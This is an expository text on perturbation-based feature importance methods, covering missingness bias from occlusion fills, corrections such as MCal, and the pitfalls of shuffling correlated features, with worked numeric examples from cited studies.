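With the likelihoods next to a dog's head, the average dog probability is 0.80. The odds fall from 9 to 4, so the weight of evidence is 1.17. With the general likelihoods, the average is 0.59 and the weight of evidence is 2.6.

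The original version of the method used the general likelihoods, which assume that a window's content is independent of its surroundings. This is a poor assumption for photographs. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a red pixel, which is very unlikely to appear in a clear blue sky. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore drew samples that depended on the nearby pixels. On the photographs they show, the resulting maps concentrated more on the object, while maps made with the general likelihoods gave high values to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbors.

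A more concentrated map isn't necessarily more accurate, however, and using the surroundings to fill in a region changes what the map measures. A region now gets a high value only if it affects the prediction and is hard to guess from what surrounds it. In the example, the ear's value falls by more than half because a dog's head usually has an ear next to it. The lower value is reasonable as a measure of the information the ear adds to its surroundings, but it is misleading if the question is whether the network uses the ear.

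The statistical model that Zintgraf and colleagues used was also much simpler than the one in the example. It filled a window of 10 × 10 pixels using the rest of a 14 × 14 patch, a frame about two pixels wide. The model was a multivariate normal distribution over pixel values, a bell curve in many dimensions. It can continue a color or a gradient across the window, but it is unlikely to produce a convincing ear.

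Sarpong and Commey name the need for a statistical model as the method's drawback. Another drawback is the number of times the network must run. A 10-pixel window moved one pixel at a time across a 224-pixel image has 46,225 positions, so 10 samples at each require 462,250 runs. Zintgraf and colleagues needed between 20 minutes (for AlexNet) and 70 minutes (for VGG) per image. Current hardware is much faster, but the method still needs as many runs.

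### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Jain and colleagues measured how black, a common fill, distorts a network's predictions. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks of similar size, a convolutional ResNet-50 and a small *vision transformer*, which processes an image as a set of patches. They blacked out more and more patches of 16 × 16 pixels for the ResNet-50, but removed the patches from the vision transformer's input.

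With half of each photograph blacked out at random, the ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes more often, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. These answers are in a sense reasonable, since a picture full of black squares looks a bit like a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this systematic shift in predictions *missingness bias*.

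The order of patch removal made surprisingly little difference to the pattern. A gradient map of a ResNet-50 gave a rough guide to which patches were relevant. When the *least* relevant patches were removed first, the ResNet-50 still changed its predictions quickly. After a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions mostly had little to do with the original class, as measured using WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings. The vision transformer kept its original prediction for much longer, and when the prediction did change, it was usually to a related class, such as from "flatworm" to "sea slug".

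A gradient map could be wrong about which patches are irrelevant, so the early changes alone don't prove that the black squares caused them. Jain and colleagues made the case much stronger by training another ResNet-50 on photographs with half the patches blacked out. This network kept its predictions far longer than the ordinary one as patches were removed. The remaining patches must therefore have contained enough information to recognize many of the photographs, and the ordinary network was not using it.

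The bias also appeared when the replacement was the dataset's average color, one random color per image, or a random color for every pixel. It appeared with superpixels and in several other convolutional networks too. Blur reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. It was weaker with very large patches, perhaps because they create fewer edges for the same covered area.

These experiments are most relevant to methods that hide many regions at once. Ordinary occlusion covers only one window per run, and a 16 × 16 patch is about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image, so the bias in an occlusion map might be much smaller. Jain and colleagues didn't measure it. They also augmented their training images only with simple crops and flips. Some newer training methods hide parts of images at random, which would probably make a network less sensitive to black squares.

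### Eight colors and a failed test

Jain and colleagues also studied how the bias affects LIME. They made explanations with eight fill colors, obtained by setting red, green and blue each to either its minimum or its maximum. For every pair of colors, they compared the $k$ patches that ranked highest:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$J$ is the number of patches that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share no patches. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, so their $J$ is about 0.05.

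Across the 28 pairs of colors, the explanations for the ResNet-50 agreed barely more than random ones. This is compatible with Sokol and Flach's finding that different fixed colors behave much alike, because they measured the average change in probability over many images and many random sets of segments. Red and blue fills can cause equally large changes on average and still produce different rankings for a particular photograph. Anyone interpreting a single map should therefore compare the rankings.

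The next experiment was a removal test, which takes away the highest-ranked patches first and checks how soon the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues compared four explanations for each network:

| Source of the explanation | Effect on the ResNet-50 (patches blacked out) | Effect on the vision transformer (patches left out) |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | All four changed predictions at about the same rate | Changed predictions fastest |
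| The same design, trained from a different random start | | Second fastest |
| The other network | | Changed few predictions |
| Random ranking | | Changed few predictions |

On the ResNet-50, random explanations did as well as real ones. The black squares changed the predictions wherever they were, so the test couldn't have distinguished good explanations from bad ones, and the result doesn't show that the real ones contained no information. With the ResNet-50 trained on partly blacked-out photographs, the explanations did score differently, and the network's own scored best.

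This is a problem for research that compares explanation methods, because many studies rank them with a removal test.

### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer can process an image with parts missing. It cuts the image into patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a *token*, and adds information about the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so researchers can remove a patch by dropping its token, and the remaining tokens keep their original positions. A convolutional network can't leave out patches this way because it slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels.

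Token dropping gives an estimate of the score with the window missing, $f(x_{\setminus W})$, so it can separate an importance value into the effect of losing the window and the effect of the replacement content. Suppose a transformer's dog logit is 5.0 for the full photograph, 4.2 without the ear's tokens and 3.4 with the ear painted black. Losing the ear then accounts for 0.8 of the drop and the black paint for the other 0.8. A researcher could repeat this for every patch and publish the effect of the paint as a second map.

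Dropping tokens probably explains only part of the contrast with the ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the vision transformer as well, it was still much less biased than the ResNet-50, although dropping tokens reduced the bias further. The type of network therefore made a large difference in itself.

Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs of everyday scenes and checked whether the networks still detected the same other objects. The vision transformer's answers changed less. This could be because dropping tokens disturbs the image less, or because the transformer relied less on people to recognize the other objects.

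Dropping tokens has practical limits too. It requires access to the inside of the model, and if a window covers only part of a patch, the researcher has to drop the whole patch or keep it. The shortened input is also unfamiliar to a transformer trained only on complete images. That seems to have done little harm in this case, since training with half the tokens missing hardly changed the transformer's behavior.

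Later results show that transformers can still show missingness bias when the fill is black. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumor in a brain scan. After they blacked out irrelevant patches, the model classified the scan as healthy, even though the tumor was still visible.

### Correcting the outputs

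Instead of making the altered image more natural, some methods adjust the network's response to it. Qiu and colleagues keep the gray fill but estimate how normal each covered image looks. Their *inlier score* $s$ is 0 for a fully gray image and 1 for the original, and images in between get intermediate values. The importance value becomes

$$I^{+}(W) = p(c \mid x) - s \cdot p(c \mid \tilde{x}_W)$$

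The new formula gives less weight to predictions on unusual images, which can make the problem worse for occlusion. Suppose the dog probability is 0.9 and stays at 0.9 when a gray square covers some grass, but the square lowers $s$ to 0.75. Ordinary occlusion gives the grass a value of 0, while the new formula gives it 0.23 only because the gray square makes the image unusual.

Qiu and colleagues applied the same correction to RISE, a related method, with mixed results. On an ordinary removal test, the corrected version did 1–3% better on ImageNet and 13–29% worse on a smaller dataset. It did better on both in a modified test, but that test also multiplies the predictions by the inlier score. Training the part that calculates this score for ImageNet took 144 hours on four GPUs.

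MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, is much cheaper. It takes the list of logits $z$ that the network produces for a partly covered input and applies a linear correction:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix (not a window) and $b$ is a list of constants, one per class. For $m$ classes there are $m^2 + m$ numbers to fit, which is 20 for a network that sorts brain scans into four classes. The network itself doesn't change. The procedure is:

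1. Run the network on original inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Cover parts of the same inputs at random and record the logits.
3. Fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected logits for the covered inputs lead to the original predictions.

For example, a scan might have a tumor logit of 3 and a healthy logit of 1. Black patches on irrelevant parts of the scan change these to 1 and 2, so the network classifies the scan as healthy. If MCal has learned to add 1 to the tumor logit and subtract 1 from the healthy logit, the corrected values are 2 and 1, which restores the tumor classification.

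The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false optimum. Each fit that Sridhar and colleagues timed took at most five seconds. The bias grows with the covered share of the input, so they recommend a separate correction for each share, such as one for 10% and another for 20%.

### How well does MCal work?

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), two of exam questions and three of tables. They measured missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without the covering:

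$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of covered inputs. If a model calls half of the original scans healthy and 80% of the covered ones, the bias is 0.19. If the shares don't change, it is 0.

On one of the image datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009. Filling the patches with the average color reduced it only to 0.097, and modifying the transformer to ignore the covered patches reduced it only to 0.15. Training on covered images left a bias of 0.0007 to 0.027 across the three image datasets. On one of the tabular datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.10 to 0.00002, while the model's built-in way of handling missing values increased it to 0.21. A model designed to accept missing inputs can therefore still be biased by them.

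These results are impressive for a correction that takes seconds to fit, but the comparison with retraining isn't quite even. MCal used a separate correction for each covered share, while a single retrained model handled all of them. With one correction for all shares, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

The measure also misses errors that cancel out. Suppose the covering makes a model classify 20 sick patients as healthy and 20 healthy patients as sick. The class shares stay the same, so the bias is 0 despite 40 wrong answers. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improved accuracy at every covered share, which makes this less of a concern in their tests.

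They also report better explanations from LIME and SHAP on the brain scans. Their test keeps only the highest-ranked patches visible and measures how much confidence the model loses. But MCal is trained to preserve the original prediction when patches are covered, so the corrected model could lose less confidence even if the patches were ranked no better.

The simplest kind of correction, adding a constant to the logit, would not change the order of the windows in an importance map. Suppose the tumor logit is 3.0 for the original scan and falls to 2.5, 1.8 and 1.0 when three windows are covered in turn. The importance values are the drops, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0. If MCal adds 1 to the tumor logit of every covered scan, the values become −0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, which are in the same order. If it also adds 1 to the logit of the original scan, the map doesn't change.

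A correction that mixes the logits of different classes can change the order. But MCal takes only the logits as input, not which window was covered. If hiding a tumor and painting a black square on healthy tissue produce the same logits, MCal corrects both in the same way. It can remove a typical shift toward "healthy", but it can't separate out the part of a particular drop that came from the fill. MCal is likely to help more with LIME, in which the covered share of the image can vary from run to run.

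Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explanation methods use. They focus on whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, while MCal addresses the shift toward particular classes.

### Which network does the map describe?

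The main remedies differ in cost and in the network that the resulting map describes:

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness | The map describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fills | Many runs, or a slow image generator | New content may resemble the old or add something else | The original network |
| Training on covered inputs | A new training run, about 20 hours on four GPUs for the ResNet-50 | Training may change which evidence the network uses | The retrained network |
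| Dropping tokens | Access to the inside of a transformer, and windows that match its patches | Short inputs may be unfamiliar | The original network with some of its input removed |
| MCal | Logits for pairs of original and covered inputs | The correction can't depend on the window | The original network plus a correction |

Retraining creates the largest gap between the network being tested and the one people use. Jain and colleagues point out that conclusions about the retrained network might not hold for the original. For instance, a network retrained on many images of dogs without heads may learn to recognize paws. A map would then correctly show that the head matters little to this network, but it would be wrong about the original.

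MCal changes less, since all the image processing stays the same. Sridhar and colleagues nevertheless say that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend the corrected version for use. If a hospital uses the corrected model, a map of that model is the right one. If it uses the original, a map of the corrected model is an estimate of how the original would respond to missing content if black squares didn't bias it. That estimate may be useful, but the caption should mention the correction.

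MCal may also correct too much. The target in step 3 is the original prediction, even if the covered patches contained the entire tumor. An unbiased model should then become less sure that there is a tumor, but the correction counteracts that drop in confidence and could make important regions look less important than they are.

The uncorrected map can still be useful. The response to a dark square partly shows how a self-driving car's network would respond to a patch of mud on the camera. The fill's own effect needs to be removed only when the question is about the content it replaced.

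For networks that can't drop tokens, a simple check is to record the most probable class for every window, as Zeiler and Fergus did. If covering a dog's face changes the label to "tennis ball" and there is a ball in the picture, the lost face is a natural explanation. If covering some sky changes the label to "crossword puzzle", the square itself is the more likely cause. Repeating the map with a second fill also helps if the two fills fail in different ways. A black fill and a blurred one make a better pair than black and white, which have equally sharp edges.

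## Shuffling inputs that are correlated

Across-example shuffling uses real values but can combine them in ways that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model then has to *extrapolate*, which means producing an output where it had no training examples. As with missingness bias, part of the measured change may occur because the input is strange.

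Sometimes a formula makes the problem unavoidable. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes features of telescope images, one of which is calculated from three others:

$$\text{DENS} = \log_{10}\frac{\text{SIZE}}{\text{WIDTH} \times \text{LENGTH}}$$

An image with a size of 1,000, a width of 10 and a length of 20 has a density of 0.70. If shuffling changes the size to 100,000, the formula gives a density of 2.70, but the shuffled row still contains 0.70.

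### Two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and always agree, so $x_1 = x_2$. Their readings have variance $v$, and the label is the temperature. Model A uses only the first thermometer, $f = x_1$, while model B averages the two, $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$. Both models predict every real example perfectly, so we can't tell them apart using real data.

Shuffling the first thermometer's readings can give the two models different errors. Suppose it was 10 degrees on one day and 30 on another, and shuffling swaps the first thermometer's readings for those days. The colder day now has readings of 30 and 10. Model A predicts 30 for that day, a squared error of 400, and model B predicts 20, a squared error of 100.

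On average, the squared difference between two independent readings is $2v$. With $x_1'$ as the shuffled reading, the importance of the first thermometer is therefore

$$\text{A: } E\big[(x_1' - x_1)^2\big] = 2v \qquad\qquad \text{B: } E\Big[\Big(\frac{x_1' - x_1}{2}\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{v}{2}$$

Shuffling the second thermometer gives 0 for model A and $v/2$ for model B. The importances are therefore $(2v, 0)$ for model A and $(v/2, v/2)$ for model B, although the models agree on all real data.

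Shuffling both readings together, so that each day receives the pair from some other day, gives $2v$ for both models. The two columns need the same shuffle because, with separate shuffles, the errors of the two readings would partly cancel and model B would get only $1.5v$.

The example also shows how shuffling can underestimate or overestimate the importance of correlated features. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) warns that it can underestimate them, because the model can get similar information from the feature that stayed in place. This happens in model B, where the two features' importances add up to $v$ although the pair's importance is $2v$. Shuffling can also overestimate them, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit the real data perfectly, however large they are. With weights of 10 and −9, the importances would be $200v$ and $162v$.

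### Ten features with known weights

Hooker and Mentch tested shuffling on simulated data for which they knew the correct ranking:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ was weak noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent, except that the first two had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. Each of the 50 simulations drew 2,000 observations and used them to train a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units.

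With a correlation of 0, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same weight, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger weight.

In a second version, Hooker and Mentch gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ weights of 0.8 and varied the number of observations from 100 to 5,000. Larger datasets removed the bias when the correlation was weak, but the pair still ranked too high when the correlation was strong.

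The result seems less robust for neural networks than for forests. When *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* repeated the test with different software, the forests again inflated the pair's importance, but the neural networks gave values close to those for independent features. Those networks fit new data almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.99), so they may have learned something close to the true linear formula even where they had no data.

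### Why the linear models got it right

As noted earlier, shuffling feature $j$ raises the squared loss of a perfect linear model by $2w_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$ on average, where $w_j$ is the feature's weight. Hooker and Mentch prove that the same formula holds on the training data for an imperfect linear model, provided that least squares set its weights. The proof is short. If the model's original error on example $i$ is $r_i$, its error after shuffling is $r_i + w_j(x_{ij} - x_{ij}')$. Squaring this gives three terms:

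1. The first, $r_i^2$, is the original loss, so the subtraction removes it.
2. The second contains $r_i$ times the change in the feature. It averages to zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature in the model.
3. The third is $w_j^2(x_{ij} - x_{ij}')^2$, which averages to twice the squared weight times the variance.

No other feature appears in the result, so correlation can affect it only by changing the fitted weights. Shuffling therefore doesn't automatically give correlated features higher importance. In this simulation, the linear model's predictions are also correct for impossible combinations of inputs, because the true relationship is linear everywhere.

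Forests extrapolate differently because each tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average label of the training examples in a box. Hooker and Mentch give an example in which the label depends only on $x_1$, and an irrelevant $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Suppose shuffling changes an example from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), where there is almost no training data. Some trees cover this point with a box that extends from the low values and predict about 0.1, while others cover it with a box that extends from the high values and predict about 0.9. If the trees are evenly split, the forest predicts 0.5. The correct answer is still 0.1, so shuffling $x_2$ adds error and $x_2$ seems to matter.

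This doesn't fully explain the simulation with ten features, in which both correlated features affect the label. Hooker and Mentch add that the two features together carry a strong signal, so trees split on at least one of them more often. For neural networks, they found that the predictions of 100 networks trained on similar data varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. Under squared loss, fluctuations in either direction increase the measured importance.

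### Different methods answer different questions

The alternatives to unrestricted shuffling also change the meaning of "important". For the two thermometers, they give these values:

| Method | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted shuffling | How does this function respond if one input changes alone? | $2v$ and 0 | $v/2$ and $v/2$ |
| Shuffling the pair together | How much does this function depend on the pair? | $2v$ | $2v$ |
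| Conditional shuffling | What does this feature add, given the others? | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Removing one feature and retraining | Could another model do without it? | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Unrestricted shuffling is also called *marginal*, because it draws a feature's values without regard to the other features. *Conditional shuffling* exchanges values only between examples whose other features are similar. If the second thermometer reads 10, the first reading can only be exchanged for another 10, so the input doesn't change and both features get an importance of 0 in both models.

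One way to keep a shuffled feature consistent with the others is to sort the examples into bins by those other features and shuffle within each bin. Another is to shuffle only the part of the feature that the others can't predict, as *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) proposes. For example, if height predicts weights of 60 and 80 kilograms for two people who actually weigh 65 and 77, the unpredicted parts are +5 and −3. Swapping them gives weights of 57 and 85, which still fit the people's heights. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) describes an intermediate method that lets the user choose which features to condition on, such as sex but not income.

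Conditional shuffling reduces extrapolation, but it can rank a feature below one with a much smaller weight. In the simulation with ten features, the true formula gives $x_1$ an importance of 0.167 when all features are independent. With a correlation of 0.9, its conditional importance is 0.033, less than the 0.044 for $x_7$, which has half the weight. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider such underestimation as concerning as extrapolation.

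Whether lower importance values for correlated inputs are a flaw depends on the purpose. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area contain overlapping information. Someone who wants to know what each one adds may want lower values for both, while someone who only wants to know which features are useful for prediction may not.

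Zhu and Apley suggest a compromise that changes a feature in small steps, measures the effect of each step on examples near that value, and adds up the effects. For the thermometers, this gives $(v, 0)$ and $(v/4, v/4)$, so it distinguishes the two models without combining readings of 10 and 30 degrees. But even a small step makes two readings that always agree differ, so the method still depends on how the model behaves just outside the data.

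### Groups and retraining

Shuffling correlated features as a group keeps their relationship intact and avoids dividing the credit between them. The group's importance can't be calculated from the features' separate importances. For the true formula in the simulation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have importances of 0.17 each at a correlation of 0.9, but shuffling them together gives about 0.63, which is more than their sum because they usually change the output in the same direction.

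A group of features shuffled together gets only one importance value, so some methods try to divide that value among the features. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (Maasland, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that shuffles each pair of features, retrains the model and gives each feature a weighted average of its own importance and those of its pairs, with more weight for stronger correlations. The method recovered the correct order of importance when $x_1$ and $x_2$ had equal weights. When $x_1$ was instead correlated with the irrelevant $x_6$, the method shifted importance from $x_1$ to $x_6$, so it is a poor choice for deciding which of two correlated features matters.

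Removing a feature and retraining avoids extrapolation, since both models receive only real combinations of features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, with squared loss and the best possible predictor, conditional shuffling increases the loss by exactly twice as much as removal and retraining. Suppose the label equals a feature that, given the others, is 4 or 6 with equal probability. A model retrained without the feature predicts 5 and has a squared error of 1. With conditional shuffling, the original model receives the right value half the time and the wrong one half the time, so its squared error is either 0 or 4 and averages 2.

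The two methods may still differ for a particular network. Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote Christoph Molnar's objection that retraining shifts the interpretation from one model to the learning algorithm. They reply that the methods estimate the same property of the data. Their reply is convincing if a researcher wants to understand the data, but an importance map describes one trained network, and for that purpose Molnar's objection seems decisive.

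Retraining can also produce false positives. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, added noise features that were correlated with the real ones but contained no further information about the label. In many settings, a test that shuffled the noise features and retrained the model found them significant well over the intended 5% of the time. Drawing the replacement values conditionally on the other features before retraining kept the rate near 5%. They call this combination "essentially the gold standard", but it requires a new model and a good estimate of how the features depend on each other.

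### A restricted shuffle

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues proposed a new form of conditional shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, a paper they entered in a 2024 competition. The new form addresses a weakness of shuffling only the unpredicted part. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, a prediction of 0.95 plus a borrowed remainder of 0.1 gives 1.05, which is impossible. Their method works as follows:

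1. Replace every value by the corresponding value of a normal distribution, so that the median becomes 0 and the top 2.5% lie above about 1.96.
2. Predict the feature from the others on this new scale.
3. Shuffle the remainders between examples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale, which keeps them within the range of the data.

They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a *Gaussian copula*, meaning that they follow a multivariate normal distribution after step 1. Many relationships don't satisfy this. Suppose $x_1$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and $x_2 = x_1^2$. If $x_2$ is 4, $x_1$ is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so the best prediction of $x_1$ is 0, as it is for every other value of $x_2$. The remainder is then all of $x_1$, so the method could pair $x_1 = 0$ with $x_2 = 4$, just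 as an unrestricted shuffle could.

On the simulation with ten features, which has a Gaussian copula, the method's values for linear models and neural networks nearly matched the correct conditional importances, while its values for forests varied more. This shows that the method measures conditional importance well when its assumption holds. Borgonovo and colleagues also used the conditional values as the ground truth for unrestricted shuffling, so the comparison doesn't show that unrestricted shuffling was wrong about the linear models.

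Their results for the Boston Housing dataset, which describes house values with 13 features, are stronger evidence of a real problem. One of their models was a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features. Unrestricted shuffling gave ZN, a measure of zoning, an importance of about 220. A model that always predicted the average house value would have a squared error of about 84, the variance of the values, so shuffling this one column did far more damage than discarding every feature. The restricted shuffle reduced ZN's importance to 0.72.

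However, a second restricted method, which uses *knockoffs* (artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones), gave ZN a value of 54. The gap between 0.72 and 54 shows that a feature's value can depend heavily on how the shuffle is restricted. Extrapolation had little effect on the results for the forest and, overall, for the neural network, although the network's value for access to highways was about four times as high without the restriction.

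### Is an impossible input a fair test?

If the first thermometer breaks tomorrow and always reads 30, model A will fail and model B's error will be half as large. Conditional shuffling and retraining assign that thermometer an importance of 0 in both models, so they can't reveal this risk. Unrestricted shuffling can, because it tests the models on inputs where the thermometers disagree, before any such disagreement occurs. Unusual inputs are legitimate for testing how a particular trained model responds.

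Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this view for *Shapley values*, which average a feature's contribution over all the groups of other features it could join. They distinguish a property in the world from the number fed into an algorithm. The temperature can't be 10 and 30 degrees at once, but a computer can receive both numbers. Changing one of these numbers is an intervention on the algorithm, whatever the causal relations outside it.

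Conditioning can also make Shapley values misleading. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $f = x_1$. For an input with two 1s, the conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ is ¼, although the function ignores $x_2$, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The unrestricted Shapley value is 0. Conditional *shuffling* never assigns importance to a feature that the function ignores, but it can assign zero importance to one that the function uses.

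Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between unrestricted and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. In a loan model, changing the features ranked highest by the unrestricted values lowered applicants' predicted risk of default much more than changing those ranked highest by the conditional values. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test changed features separately, as the unrestricted values assume. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response to a drug, the conditional values identified more of those 40 than the unrestricted values did.

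The critics partly agree. Hooker and colleagues distinguish a "model audit", which describes a fixed function, from their own aim of learning about the true relationship. But even in an audit, unrestricted shuffling gives a lot of weight to inputs that may never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) warns that someone could exploit this by changing a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs to alter the explanation of its behavior on familiar ones.

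The disagreement varies between datasets. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared rankings under the two kinds of sampling using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ ranged from 0.47–0.58 for California house prices to 0.80–0.82 for insurance data. The study recommends reporting results from both kinds of sampling when features are strongly correlated. Plotting the predictions before and after shuffling is also useful, because it would immediately reveal a case like the Boston regression.

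### Neighboring patches

Neighboring patches of a photograph are correlated, like the two thermometers, because they often share a color, a texture or an edge. Suppose two networks recognize a dog equally well from its coat, but one relies on a single patch and the other averages two neighboring patches. Unrestricted shuffling would assign high importance to one patch in the first network and lower importance to each of two patches in the second. Both maps would describe their networks correctly, but the important patch on the first map need not contain more information about the dog than its neighbor.

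Swapping a patch between photographs also creates unrealistic images, such as a dog with a square of brick wall in the middle of its back. In aligned chest X-rays, like those of Cedro and Chlebus, the new patch at least shows similar anatomy. But it may still be brighter than its surroundings, or its edge may cut through a rib, and a network could react to that edge.

Conditional shuffling is hard to apply to image patches. A 16 × 16 color patch contains 768 numbers and its eight neighbors contain 6,144, so practically no two photographs have matching surroundings. Zhu and Apley point out that with many correlated features, the bins must be so wide to contain several examples that shuffling within them again causes extrapolation. The Gaussian copula assumption is also doubtful for pixels, because a position near the edge of an object may contain either fur or sky but rarely a mixture. A good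 image generator could supply better replacements, but a patch that its neighbors predict well would then get a low value, as the dog's ear did in prediction difference analysis, even if the network relies on that patch.

Retraining without each patch in turn would require 196 training runs for a 14 × 14 grid. Most of the importance values would probably be close to zero, since the other 195 patches usually contain enough information to recognize the object.

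Shuffling blocks of neighboring patches is more practical. A block of 2 × 2 patches from another photograph keeps its internal edges and textures, and it has half as much border per changed pixel as a single patch. Larger blocks create fewer strange combinations but locate the evidence less precisely. If the block is the whole photograph, every input is real, but the map has only one value.

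## Regions that duplicate or depend on each other

Even when two regions are uncorrelated across photographs, a network can respond to either one alone or only to both together. Covering one window at a time gives importance values that are too low in the first case and too high in the second.

Suppose the score is 1 when regions A and B are both visible and 0 when both are covered. With *redundancy*, either region is enough. For example, a network might recognize a dog from its face or from its coat. With *cooperation*, the network needs both regions. For example, it might output "dogsled" only when both the dogs and the sled are visible.

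| Visible regions | Score with redundancy | Score with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, where the two regions are redundant, covering either one leaves the score unchanged, so each has an importance of 0. In the second, where the network needs both regions, covering either one removes the whole score, so each has an importance of 1. The importance values add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, although covering both regions lowers the score by exactly 1 in each.

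If $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the *interaction* between A and B is

$$\Delta_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

The interaction between regions A and B is −1 for full redundancy, +1 for full cooperation and 0 if their contributions add up. Most real cases probably lie in between. If A alone gives a score of 0.7, B alone gives 0.6, both give 0.9 and neither gives 0, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.4, which is partial redundancy.

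Ordinary occlusion already supplies the first three of these scores, so testing a pair takes only one more run, with both regions covered. But an image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs. Because importance values alone don't reveal interactions, Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) developed a more efficient way to estimate all the pairwise interactions in a stretch of DNA, described in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*.

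### Necessary or sufficient?

Removing a region while everything else stays visible tests whether the region is *necessary*. Keeping only that region tests whether it is *sufficient*. If $N$ is the set of all regions, the two measurements for region A are

$$\text{Nec}_A = v(N) - v(N \setminus A) \qquad\qquad \text{Suf}_A = v(A) - v(\emptyset)$$

Occlusion measures necessity. The two tests can rank the same regions in opposite orders. Suppose a photograph gets 0.8 points if the dog's face or coat is visible (either suffices), plus 0.2 points if its collar is visible:

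| Region | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0 | 0.8 |
| Coat | 0 | 0.8 |
| Collar | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An occlusion map of this photograph would show only the collar. The map would correctly show what happens when one region is hidden, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the network recognizes dogs mainly by their collars.

In the sufficiency test, keeping one patch out of 196 means filling 99.5% of the image, so the fill can affect the score much more than it does in ordinary occlusion. A single small patch is also rarely enough to recognize anything. Research on images therefore usually looks for sufficient sets of patches.

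### Several sufficient sets in one photograph

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. It defines a *minimal sufficient explanation* as a set of patches that keeps the network confident when no smaller part of the set is enough on its own. The network usually counts as confident if it gives at least 90% of the probability it gave for the whole photograph.

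*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search of 5,000 ImageNet photographs for sufficient sets, which are sets of patches that are enough on their own for the network to classify the image. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set that took up at most 20% of the image. About 30% had more than one set, even when the sets could share at most one patch. In those photographs, hiding a single patch usually leaves at least one set intact, so an occlusion map may be almost blank.

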